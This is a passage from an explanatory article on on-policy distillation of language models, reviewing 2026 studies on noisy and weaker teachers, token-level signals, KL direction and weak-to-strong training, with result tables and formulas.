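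They then trained three students, one on all the answers, one only on those with noisy signals and one only on the rest. All three reached similar accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition exam, after a similar number of training steps. If a student improves as much from misleading signals as from sound ones, the improvement is unlikely to come from imitating the teacher's knowledge.

The split is crude because Ding and Zhang judged the signal only on the final answer. The student's responses ran to thousands of tokens, so the "noisy" group may have contained plenty of useful guidance along the way. The exam has 30 problems and they sampled four answers to each, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

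Their explanation is that training mostly suppresses tokens to which the student had given a low probability. The signal was almost exactly zero for about half of all tokens, mainly those the student was sure of. Training on the least probable 20% of tokens worked as well as training on all of them. Replacing the teacher's signal on those tokens with a fixed −0.5 also matched ordinary on-policy distillation, while a fixed +0.2 made the student collapse into garbled output. When they made the negative signal stronger at positions where the student was more uncertain, accuracy on the exam rose from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for distillation from the 4B teacher.

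Much of that rise probably did not come from new ability. The untrained student scored 46.6% when Ding and Zhang simply switched thinking mode on. Their training lengthened the student's answers from about 4,500 tokens to 23,000, and most of the gain disappeared when they excluded positions where words such as "wait" or "but" were likely candidates. Training still brought some improvement with thinking mode on, raising the score to 52.5%.

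*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about a related method, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that can see a reference solution. Seeing the solution hardly changed the teacher's probabilities, and in mathematics most of the gain came from passing on thinking-mode behaviour to the student.

However, the choice of teacher matters more than it would if the only effect were to suppress improbable tokens. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained students on 7,000 problems that two teachers had both solved and on 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six sets of competition mathematics problems.

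| Student | Teacher | Before training | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4B with extra reinforcement learning | 13.0 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary 8B | 13.0 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1.5B with extra reinforcement learning | 25.5 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Ordinary 7B | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.9 |

The student's results barely depended on whether the teacher could solve the problems, which supports Ding and Zhang. But they varied by up to 13 points with the choice of teacher, which counts against the idea that the teacher is dispensable. Yang and colleagues attribute this variation to where in an answer the teacher is uncertain and spreads probability over several continuations. When they gave an unsuccessful teacher the successful one's pattern of uncertainty without changing its preferred tokens, the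 student improved.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that confound by keeping thinking mode off throughout, and the choice of teacher still mattered. The strongest of the four teachers gave the worst result, leaving the student near 2% on AIME 2025. Averaged over whole responses, that teacher's signal was higher on the student's wrong answers than on its right ones. So noise can do harm when it affects the response as a whole, and Ding and Zhang's test of the final answer would not detect this. Wang and colleagues also found that the untrained student nearly matched the trained one when allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On-policy distillation therefore seems mainly to help a student find answers it could already produce with enough attempts.

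### A theory of noisy experts

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why on-policy training can work despite noise. In its theory, the student does imitate the teacher, and it can recover what the teacher would have written without the noise. At every step, the teacher follows a clean expert with probability $1-\eta$ and samples from a noise distribution with probability $\eta$. The main results assume that $\eta$ and the noise distribution are known to the student, and that the clean expert is one of the models the student could become.

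If the student trains on text the noisy teacher has written, the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the text. With 1% noise, only about one text of 1,000 tokens in 23,000 contains no corrupted token, and everything after a corrupted token continues from a mistake. If the student writes and asks the teacher for the next token at each position, a bad label spoils only that position, because the text goes on with the student's own token. The number of rounds needed is then at most proportional to

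$$\frac{H^2 \log N}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\eta)^2},$$

where $H$ is the length, $N$ the number of candidate models and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Knowing the noise matters because the method adds the same noise to the student's predictions before comparing them with the teacher's labels.

Sriraman and colleagues do not need that knowledge if the clean expert always chooses a single token, the noise gives no token a probability above $\rho$, and $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$. The last condition keeps the right token the most probable one at every step. With $\rho = 0.1$, the teacher can be noisy 80% of the time ($\eta = 0.8$), since the right token still has a probability of at least 20% and no wrong one exceeds 8%. If the noise always picks the same wrong token, the teacher must be noisy less than 50% of the time. The theory of random label noise also requires the right label to remain the most probable,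 and a teacher with a systematic error on most inputs of some kind fails this requirement in both settings.

The guarantee holds for whichever direction of the KL divergence gives the smaller value, but the direction did matter in one of the two experiments. The researchers compared copying the teacher's text, ordinary on-policy distillation, and their variant, in which the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling. On sums with 20% noise, their variant reached perfect accuracy with either direction, and the other methods learned nothing. That test favoured their variant because the teacher produced only noise after the first error, and sampled text contains more errors.

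On school mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter teacher taught a student about a quarter its size. Raising the teacher's temperature to 4 added the noise and cut the teacher's accuracy from 60% to zero. Only the variant with reverse KL learned anything. Forward KL requires a student to cover every token to which the teacher gives meaningful probability, which is hard for a small model when the teacher spreads its probability so widely. A higher temperature also leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, so the teacher's most likely token at any given position was the same as before.

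Reverse KL can fail to pass on the teacher's uncertainty, which is a drawback when that uncertainty is worth learning. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher was highly uncertain at 18.5% of tokens and the student at only 6.8% after training.

### When the teacher is weaker than the student

A noisy teacher need not be weak, and all of Ding and Zhang's teachers were larger than their student. With a weaker teacher, on-policy distillation has the same defect as any other form of imitation, because the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) saw an 8B student improve at first under a 4B teacher and then level off. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reports more direct harm. When a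 weak teacher wrote four tokens at selected points in the student's answers, the student's accuracy fell, and it fell further when the teacher did this at more points.

Park and colleagues avoid the ceiling by letting a program that checks final answers decide what the student should learn. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the update that the checker's reward calls for, and $\mathbf{d}$ the direction, scaled to length one, in which reinforcement learning had changed the teacher. The student receives

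$$\mathbf{g} + \lambda\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

With $\mathbf{d} = (1,0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, an update of $(0.3, 0.4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.4)$, and one of $(-0.3, 0.4)$ becomes $(-0.6, 0.4)$. The teacher can speed up a change that the reward supports, even one that leads away from the teacher, but cannot start a change by itself. Students reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, and then outperformed the teacher.

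*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using the teacher's signal only on prompts where the teacher passes a reliability check. In both methods, the check helps guard against the teacher's errors, as the true next token does in pretraining. A student trained only on BM25's scores has neither a check nor a true token to learn from.
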